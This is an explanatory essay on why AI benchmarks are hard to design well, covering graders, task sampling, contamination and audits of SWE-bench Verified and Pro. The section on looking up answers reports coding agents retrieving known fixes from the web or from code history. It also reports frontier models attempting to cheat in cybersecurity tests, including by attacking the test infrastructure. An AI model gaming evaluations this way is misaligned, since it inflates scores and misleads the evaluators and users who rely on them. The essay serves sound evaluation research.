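# Why AI benchmarks are hard to design well: prompts, graders, tasks and the gap to real use

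## What a benchmark score is made of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for running and grading them, that produces a score for an AI system. The tasks may be exam questions, programs to repair or errands on a simulated website. Researchers use the scores to track progress, and companies consult them when choosing a model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes benchmarks as a common measuring instrument that is useful when time, expertise or money is short but cannot meet every objective. Even so, reliance on benchmarks for assurances that AI is safe is growing, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical publications.

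A benchmark score depends on the model's ability, but also on the choice of tasks, the wording of the instructions, the software around the model and the method of grading. The two examples below each follow a task from instructions to result, to show where each of these affects the score.

### A multiple-choice question

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the set includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. It is drawn from a larger collection of 448 questions, on which experts with or near a PhD scored 65%. Non-experts scored 34% on that collection after spending more than half an hour per question with access to the open web, compared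 with 25% for random guessing.

Suppose a question asks which of four compounds a reaction yields, and the answer key lists C. Evaluation software first puts the question into a prompt template, the fixed text and layout used to present every task to the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared the templates in four evaluation libraries and found that all four differed. One instructs the model to think step by step and end with a line containing the word "Answer" and a letter. Another leaves out the step-by-step instruction and asks only for the letter.

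The model writes its reasoning and ends with "Answer: C". A grader then determines whether the attempt succeeded. Here the grader is a pattern-matching rule that searches the reply for the letter and compares it with the answer on file. The attempt scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

Even this short process can produce errors. A model that works out the right compound but ends with its name instead of its letter may get 0 because the rule finds no letter to compare. This is called a false fail, a correct attempt graded as wrong. A model that knows nothing about the chemistry still has a one in four chance of scoring 1 by guessing.

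### A software repair task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, together with the code changes that resolved them. OpenAI later selected 500 human-checked tasks from this set, known as SWE-benchVerified. One of these tasks comes from a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, but in Python `$` matches just before a final line break as well as at the very end of the text. Grosse suggested replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`.

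The model receives the bug report and the whole codebase as it was before the fix. SWE-bench codebases average 438,000 lines, so models now usually work on them through a scaffold, which is software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, instructions and repeated turns. The agent might search for the username check, write a short script that reproduces the bug, edit the pattern and rerun some tests. The result reflects both the model and the scaffold, as Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

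The agent submits a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's tests. Some of these tests failed before the original repair and must now pass. Others passed all along and must still pass, to check that the patch has broken nothing. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) sets out the same rule for its own tasks. If any test fails, the attempt scores 0.

The Django bug shows an advantage of running tests over comparing text. The developer who fixed it did not quite follow Grosse's suggestion. Because `^` and `\A` behave alike in this setting, the developer left the start of the pattern alone and changed only the end. At least two patches are therefore correct, and tests of behaviour accept both, but a grader that matched each patch against the reference solution (the known correct patch) would reject one. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached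 Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) used a language model to write a checklist for this task from the bug report, to help summarise what agents did. The checklist requires `\A` and `\Z`, so a grader that applied it literally would have failed Django's own fix.

Tests can also give a false pass by accepting a wrong patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that this can happen because the test files don't necessarily cover everything a patch can affect.

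### Averaging, and the errors that averaging removes

A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task, or at the whole benchmark. Because models generate text with some randomness, the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Johnson and Helm accordingly define the benchmark score as an average of probabilities. With M tasks, and p₁ standing for the system's chance of passing the first task,

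score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M.

In practice, an evaluator sees only ones and zeros and averages them to estimate this quantity. A model that passes 139 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions scores 70%.

Some of the difference between that figure and the model's ability is luck. A second run might give 136 or 142 correct answers, and another 198 questions of the same kind might have suited the model slightly better or worse. These random errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and they shrink as the evaluator averages over more cases. If the questions are drawn at random and the model attempts each once, the typical random error of a 70% score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n) for n questions. That is about 3.3 percentage points for 198 questions, and halving it takes four times as many questions.

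NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation (2026) separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A thousand runs over the same 198 questions would measure the first almost exactly but leave the second uncertain, because they would include no new questions.

Systematic error shifts scores in a consistent direction for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. If the pattern-matching rule misses every answer in bold type, a model that habitually bolds its answers loses marks on each run, and it would keep losing them at the same rate over ten thousand more questions in the same format. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of models that favour a certain answer position, such as option A. These models gain marks if the correct answer tends to be in that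 position, even if more questions with the same imbalance are added. Shuffling the options would help because it would spread the correct answers across positions.

### Repeatable and wrong

Reliability is how consistent a score remains when someone repeats the measurement or changes its incidental details. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from the score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly consistent but wrong.

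A benchmark can fail to measure its construct, the ability or tendency it is meant to measure. Suppose a test titled "scientific reasoning" asks only for facts from textbooks, with no experiments to design or data to interpret. Its scores and rankings might be consistent every time it is run, but it would still be measuring recall. The scores would be evidence that a model knows many facts, but little evidence that it reasons well. Validity therefore depends on how the scores are interpreted, and the same results can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, from the field of educational testing, defines validity this way, as support for a specific interpretation and use.

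Reliability still comes first in one respect. If the ranking changed completely between Monday and Friday, there would be no stable result to interpret.

### A worked example

Suppose a model can truly solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks. On 10% of the tasks the grader rejects correct answers, because of a wrong answer key or a badly written test. And 2% of runs crash and count as failures. If these three things are independent of one another, and no wrong answer ever passes, the expected score is

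0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.617, or about 62%.

Out of 1,000 tasks, the model solves 700. Faulty grading marks 70 of those solutions wrong, and crashes eliminate about 13 more. A perfect model would score at most 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88%.

Crashes bias scores downward, even though nobody can predict which run will crash. A crash can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse, so the losses don't cancel out over more runs. Evaluators also have some choice over what counts as a crash. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same open models, some requests were refused and some replies were cut off. It retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them as failures, because it wanted to measure the hosts' reliability too. For its public benchmarking page, it normally clears such errors before reporting scores.

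Error bars don't account for these faults. With 500 tasks, the usual 95% interval around 62% runs from roughly 57% to 66%, which excludes the true figure of 70%. With a larger benchmark that had the same faults, the interval would be narrower but still centered near 62%.

Independence is a strong assumption. The score would be 70% if the faulty tasks and the crashes all fell on tasks that the model fails anyway, and 58% if they all fell on separate tasks that it solves. A plausible total also doesn't prove that the grading is sound. If the grader also passed a little over a quarter of the model's wrong answers, the score would return to 70% by accident, with many individual tasks misgraded. Real losses can be far larger than in this example. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, after repairs to the benchmark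 and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold.

Memorised answers, by contrast, raise the score. Suppose a weaker model can solve only half of the tasks, but saw the accepted answers to a random half of the benchmark during training. On the memorised half it fails only when a run crashes, so it scores 98%. It passes even the tasks with wrong keys, because it memorised the wrong answers. On the other half it scores 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 44%. Its total score is 71%.

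| Model | Tasks it can truly solve | Answers memorised | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | none | 62% |
| B | 60% | none | 53% |
| C | 50% | half | 71% |

Model C has the least ability and the highest score, and it would come out on top again if someone reran the whole benchmark.

### Three uses of a score

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to decide on their purpose first, because it shapes every later choice. The network brings together government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

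Ranking models is the use least affected by errors, as long as the errors affect all the models alike. The faulty tasks and crashes lower the scores of both A and B, so A stays ahead, though the gap narrows from 10 points to about 9. Similarly, Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a judge who marks everyone generously distorts the level of the scores but not their order. Errors that favour one model, such as C's memorised answers or a scaffold that happens to suit one company's product, ruin a ranking. Random error also does more harm when models have similar scores, since a deviation of two points is enough to swap neighbours.

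Faults shared by all models' scores matter more when estimating an absolute ability than when comparing models. A firm that wants to know what share of its bug reports an agent could resolve needs the 70% itself to be accurate. If that figure is too low, it doesn't help the firm that every other model's score is too low as well. The firm may tolerate a fair amount of random error if its plans would be the same at 67% as at 73%. It also needs tasks that resemble its own bugs, which someone who only wants to know which of two models is better can sometimes do without.

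Deciding whether a system is safe to release usually means comparing a score with a threshold, and the direction of an error then matters most. Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards to any model that can complete 65% of a set of cyberattack tasks. Model A scores 62% and is released without them, although its real ability is 70%. An equally large overestimate for a model just below the threshold would have caused some delay and unnecessary precautions. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, where a high score is reassuring, the dangerous error is the one that raises the score. Errors may not change the decision when a model is far from the threshold. A model with a true ability of 20% stays below 65% even if its score is ten points too high.

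The average may be the wrong summary for a safety decision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of attempts looks nearly harmless on average, but someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success.

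## Deciding what to measure and choosing the tasks

Designing a benchmark starts with the claim that its score should support. For the firm considering giving its bug reports to an agent, the claim might be "Working alone, this agent resolves about 60% of the bug reports our customers send us." "Working alone" rules out hints from an engineer, and "our customers send us" rules out bugs borrowed from other companies' software.

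The next step is to define the construct, including what it excludes. If the firm's idea of bug fixing includes working out what a vague complaint means, a test that uses tidied-up reports leaves out part of the skill. A test can also measure skills outside the construct. A strict answer format can turn a maths test partly into a test of following instructions, and a bias test with long, tangled passages may measure reading skill.

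The firm then describes the population, meaning all the real tasks that the claim covers, and draws a sample from it. Suppose its bug reports look like this:

| Kind of bug | Share of all reports | Agent's success rate | Share of the easy-to-grade reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix in one file | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Change across several files | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Bug that is hard to reproduce | 10% | 10% | 0% |

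Across all reports, the agent would resolve 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 61%. But the firm may prefer to use only past bugs whose fixes came with automated tests, because those are easy to grade. The agent scores 76% on these bugs, and collecting 2,000 of them instead of 200 would leave the score at about 76%. An estimate from 200 reports drawn at random from all reports would typically be off by three or four points. If the firm cares about the rarer kinds of bug, it can draw extra reports of each kind and weight the results by each kind's share of all reports.

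SWE-bench has this sort of skew. Every task in it is a bug or request that someone resolved, with tests that check the solution. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle bugs that nobody has been able to reproduce.

Anthropic recommends that teams building a product start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in a bug tracker or support queue. It also suggests checking that two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt at each task passes. A set of past failures is a sensible way to find out whether the next version is better, but a poor way to estimate how often the product works, since it leaves out everything that went well.

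### How 445 benchmarks were built

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark designers follow these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and answered 21 questions about each, covering what the designers wanted to measure, where the tasks came from, how grading worked and what the designers concluded.

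About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were of concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most of them a reader can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

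Bean and colleagues report that convenience sampling, or using whatever data is readily available, was the only method in 12.3% of cases. According to their results section, another 27.0% used it in part, but their recommendations section gives 27.0% as the overall figure. They illustrate the problem with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's AIME score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

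These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

Its eight recommendations begin with defining the construct, keeping unrelated skills out of the measurement and sampling tasks that represent the construct. Designers should also document the weaknesses of any older dataset they reuse, check for contamination, compare models statistically, study the kinds of errors models make and justify the link between the tasks and the claim. The reviewers applied this advice to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and judged the benchmark generally valid for measuring school maths. They were less comfortable with reading its scores as evidence of logical reasoning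 in general.

### Filtering tasks by difficulty

A representative sample can stop being representative when the designer filters it. Designers often try candidate tasks on current models and throw out the ones that are too easy. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, cut a pool of 23,250 questions to 7,262 by removing those that no longer separated models and those that a model could answer with little use of the image. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their ranking stayed almost the same (correlation 0.98). The filtering therefore did little harm to comparisons between models, and it widened the gap between strong and weak ones. But anyone who reads a score as the share of image questions a model can answer would get a very different figure after filtering.

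Filtering can also bias the comparison against the model used to filter. Suppose models A and B each solve 700 of 1,000 tasks, and the designer keeps the 300 that A failed. If A fails the same tasks every time and B's failures are unrelated to A's, A now scores 0% and B scores about 70%, although they are equally good. Real models share many weaknesses, so the gap would be smaller, but it is safer to filter with models that won't appear in the comparison.

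Keeping only the tasks a model fails also increases the share of broken tasks. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tasks are impossible to pass and a model solves 80% of the other 950. It fails 190 sound tasks and all 50 broken ones, so broken tasks go from 5% of the set to 21%.

Rewriting tasks to make them harder carries a similar risk. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with extra wrong options that a language model wrote. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. The paper's checking tool, itself built on language models, also flagged supposedly wrong options as correct in 22% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 10% of MMLU questions. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the accepted answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option.

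In safety tests, filtering the questions can raise scores instead. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families refused to answer. This helps confirm that the questions are harmful, but it may inflate those families' scores, since their refusals decided which questions were kept. As a check, the paper compared Claude Sonnet 4, which was used in the filtering, with Claude Opus 4.1, which was not. Sonnet scored slightly lower, 9.06 against 9.36. This is mildly reassuring, but the two models differ in other ways, and any bias could favour the whole Claude family.

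If the easy tasks are left in, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that every model passes nearly everything and the scores can't separate them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) dropped four of its 56 benchmarks for this reason. Suppose all models pass 95 of 100 tasks and the best one also passes two of the remaining five. A new model that passes four of those five does twice as well on the hard tasks, but the top score rises only from 97% to 99%. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used short coding tasks and missed the model's gains on longer ones.

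Easy tasks still belong in a benchmark that estimates how often a system succeeds in ordinary use, if ordinary use is mostly easy. They also help show when a new version has got worse at something the old one could do.

### Testing both sides of a behaviour

Some constructs involve knowing when to do something. A set of tasks that covers only the cases where a behaviour should occur will reward a model for doing it all the time.

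When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included both questions that need a search, such as today's weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. With 100 questions of the first kind and none of the second, a model that searches for everything would score 100%. Adding 100 questions of the second kind would lower its score to 50%. It took Anthropic many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to get the right balance between searching too often and too rarely.

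A test of refusals also needs harmless requests. On a set of only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything looks safest, even though it would also refuse to help with homework. The proportions matter too. If 95% of real requests are harmless, an average over equal halves gives harmful requests far more weight than they have in use, so it is clearer to report the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately.

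### Tasks that models have seen before

Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. It can happen without any intent to cheat. For example, SWE-bench tasks come from public code, and developers train models on public code and the release notes and discussions about it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark, faulty tests and contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly specify. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

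Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best reported score had risen by six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Contamination could therefore be as large as the differences people were interpreting as progress. This doesn't prove that the rise came from memory, since GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

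OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, varying its approach over up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only the ID number of the Django username task, Gemini wrote out the developer's patch rather than the slightly different one suggested in the bug report, so its training data evidently included the fix as well as the report.

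This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points the exposure added to scores. A model that can recite a fix when prompted might also have been able to write it without having seen it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tried to measure the effect in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with the official solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base produced 9%.

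When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it went from first to last of the four. The correction is deliberately harsh because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of the memorised problems by itself. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%. It also misses anything a model memorised but did not write out.

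The results for older models are less worrying. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 models ranked on original questions and on reworded versions that tested the same skill. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the rewording. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. To check that the method could detect contamination, Xiao and Cheng applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of these fell 17 places on GSM8K.

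The two results are compatible. If all developers train on much the same web pages, their models' scores rise by similar amounts and their ranking stays the same. This seems to have been true of the models Xiao and Cheng studied, which date from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3. It was clearly not true of ERNIE and DeepSeek. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which situation applies.

The best way to check for leaked benchmark items depends on who is checking. Developers can search their own training data. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a search for sequences of 13 words that appear in both the training data and the benchmarks. To test the search, the researchers planted 28 training passages in benchmark items, and it caught all of them. They also looked for a canary string, a unique marker that benchmark designers put in their files so that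 developers can find those files and remove them from training data. A person still needs to review the matches. In one benchmark, 27 tasks matched only because of stock text such as field names and timestamps. Xiao and Cheng point out that matching exact text also misses paraphrased versions of leaked questions.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, but they can check for contamination by changing the tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared 89 coding tasks with versions that had altered requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 68% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 76% to 63%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Testing people or a model known to be uncontaminated on both versions would help separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty.

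### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with internet access can find a benchmark's answers online without having memorised them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes degrees of exposure, from search results that only name the benchmark to web pages that contain both the question and its answer, which the agent can copy.

Bug-fixing benchmarks are especially vulnerable to agents looking up the answer, because the fix is usually public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reported a 2026 investigation at Cursor, which sells AI coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the agent had retrieved the known fix. The agent mostly found it on the web, but sometimes found it in the code history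 stored with the project, which included later changes.

Cursor then removed the code history and blocked internet access, except to sites needed to install software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes involved looking up the fix, that is about 55% of all tasks, yet blocking the lookups lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved the task anyway in roughly three-quarters of those cases, so counting lookups would greatly overstate how much they inflate the score. The 14-point drop is also an imperfect measure, because blocking the internet cuts off documentation that an engineer would normally use.

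Lookups can change rankings too. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last among the 18 model settings that Jain lists. Cursor has a commercial interest in the argument, since the post recommends benchmarks built on non-public code and Cursor has one, CursorBench. But it also published a result in which its own model lost the most. Jain also notes that the rate of lookups depends on the prompt, and that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the future code history from their files.

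Other evaluators have found much lower rates. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. They found successful lookups in at least 0.1% of the records for SWE-bench Verified and at least 0.3% of those for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Many of the records came from older models.

Jain's suggestion that the problem simply grows with ability is less certain. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, cheating attempts ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute found no clear link with capability and pointed to differences in training. Its count also includes tricks such as attacking the test infrastructure, so it isn't directly comparable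 with Cursor's.

Whether to block the internet depends on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. If the firm's engineers search the web all day, an agent without web access is a poor stand-in for one that has it. The firm needs to test an agent that can search for everything except the fix, which is very hard to arrange with old public bugs.

### Private and public tasks

Private tasks avoid much of this problem. If the fix has never been online, an agent with normal internet access still has to work it out. OpenAI recommends investing in tasks that experts write privately, as it did for GDPval, its test of professional work, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. NIST has also set up a programme to test models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark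 Performance*.

With private tasks, however, outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. Researchers could find wrong patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, and correct options marked wrong in MMLU-Pro, because anyone can download those benchmarks. A private set might have just as many faults, or tasks that suit its owner's product, and nobody else would know. Private tasks also may not stay private, because testing a model through its developer's online service means sending the developer the questions.

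Some public tasks also leak less than others. OpenAI's contamination check found far fewer cases in the public part of SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix for a Pro task. But Cursor's results show that agents could still find the answers online, so low contamination protects only against models recalling answers from memory.

For most purposes, a mixture of public and private tasks seems best. The designer can draw all the tasks from one population, publish a random portion along with the sampling method, and let an independent auditor inspect the rest. Readers can then see what the tasks are like, and a model that scores much higher on the public portion than on the private one was probably trained on it. The public portion needs to be fairly large for this comparison to work. With 100 public and 400 private tasks and a model that passes about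 70%, chance alone can produce a gap of ten points.

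## Finding broken tasks and wrong answer keys

Even a well-chosen set of tasks can include some that reject correct answers and some that accept wrong ones. Designers should audit the tasks for both problems before release. One audit is rarely enough, because tasks can break later and stronger models may find valid solutions that nobody anticipated.

### How to audit a benchmark

The easiest check is to run each reference solution through the grader. If a solution fails, something is wrong with the task, its grader or the software they run on. A pass is weaker evidence that the task is sound, because the solution and the tests can share a mistake. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from a project called flipt, whose developers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4,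 so the operator should return true, but the tests require false, so the original code passes and a correct version fails.

The auditor then looks at tasks that no model passes. Some are hard and others are broken, and transcripts, the full records of what a model did on each run, help to tell them apart. If several models reach the same answer by different routes and all fail, the answer key may be wrong. If an agent fixes the bug but fails because a test calls a function that nobody asked it to write, the test is probably faulty.

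People who know the subject should make the final decision. Ideally at least two of them review each task separately, and each works out an answer before looking at the key or the model's reply. They can then sort each failed run into one of three classes:

- **Task error:** the question is unclear or impossible, or its answer key is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and key are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
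- **Model error:** the question and key are sound and the model's answer is wrong.

Only the model errors should count against the model.

### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified through a review of this kind. In 2024 it had three software engineers check each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and it kept 500. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI re-examined the 138 of those 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable model or person.

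In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct patch doesn't need. One of these comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task is to make the diagrams show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing it, but that name isn't in the bug report. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.

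In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task involves `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library sympy that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a modulo p. The task description says that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developer's original change fixed this and two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem in the description but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

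If 82 of 500 tasks are unfair, a model that solves only the fair ones scores 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so the real room for improvement was about 3 points, not 19. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%.

A model can exceed this ceiling because it can pass an unfair task by guessing the missing detail or remembering it from training, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with Django's `edit_only` parameter. But a score well above 84% is a reason to check whether the model memorised or looked up fixes before crediting it with more skill.

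### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too five months later. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates this second audit to July 2026. By then, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 suspicious tasks, which an automated filter had picked out by reading the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. In one review, AI agents explored each project's code and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.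 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The engineers and the agents agreed fairly well on what kind of fault a task had, with 74% overlap. They disagreed most about tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents gave it in 4.1%. The other faults were tests that demand unstated details, prompts that omit something the tests require, and prompts that mislead the model.

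If 30% of tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 70%. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. The engineers counted 482 tasks without a known fault and 249 broken ones, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. If it passed 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed 153 of the broken ones, or more than 60%.

About 69 tasks have tests that check too little, which makes them easier to pass and explains some of this. Adding them to the 482 gives 551, or 75%, still 36 passes short. The other 36 passes must have come from tasks whose tests require something the prompt omits or contradicts. The engineers may have been stricter than necessary, and a model can probably guess some of the missing details from the style of the surrounding code. It can also get them from memory or web searches. An agent that copies the developer's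 fix will pass even the strictest test, which may be one reason Opus 4.8 Max reached 87.1% on Pro in Cursor's investigation before the company blocked lookups.

The score of 80.3% is therefore hard to interpret, because it includes wrong patches that passed and excludes correct patches that failed. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can remove the affected tasks and recalculate the score.

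### Why auditing only failures misses false passes

OpenAI's first audit selected tasks that a model often failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct patches. But tests that accept wrong patches let the model pass, so the audit left out the tasks most affected by that flaw.

Auditing only a model's failures can make the corrected score less accurate than the original. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, but 40 of those passes are false. An auditor reviews the 100 failures and finds that 50 were correct. Adding these gives 450 passes, or 90%. The model actually solved 360 + 50 = 410 tasks, or 82%, so the original score of 80% was closer to the truth.

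Sampling tasks at random avoids the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done with Claude's help right after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. The author suspects that Pro's designers collected any code change that edited a test, even if the edit only kept an old test running.

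Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, also drew tasks at random, taking 30 from SWE-bench Pro. It had ten model configurations attempt each task three times and used an LLM judge to decide whether each patch worked. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the tests gave the wrong verdict on roughly a third of all attempts. These figures are consistent only if 8.5% and 24% are both shares of all attempts. If they were shares of wrong and correct patches respectively, the overall error rate would fall between them. On the first reading, Pro's tests lowered the average score by about 15 points. Datacurve has an interest in the result, and an LLM judge also makes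 mistakes.

Auditors can also look for false passes by writing wrong answers on purpose. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes an automated version for SWE-bench. It finds the code that a patch affects and adds tests for any part that the existing tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches, keeps the ones that still pass, and writes new tests to reject them. The new tests must not depend on details of the developer's fix, or they will recreate the pylint problem.

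If reviewers can check only some of the passing patches by hand, the ones that change more than the bug report asked for are a good place to start. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* attributes 36.4% of the patches it classed as certainly wrong to faulty extra changes.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

The OpenAI audits estimate how many tasks are faulty, but not what scores would have been without the faults. Finding that out requires repairing the tasks and running the models again. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarks as Software* for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. The benchmark's designers had checked it before release using human reviewers, language models and deliberate attempts to cheat, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks.

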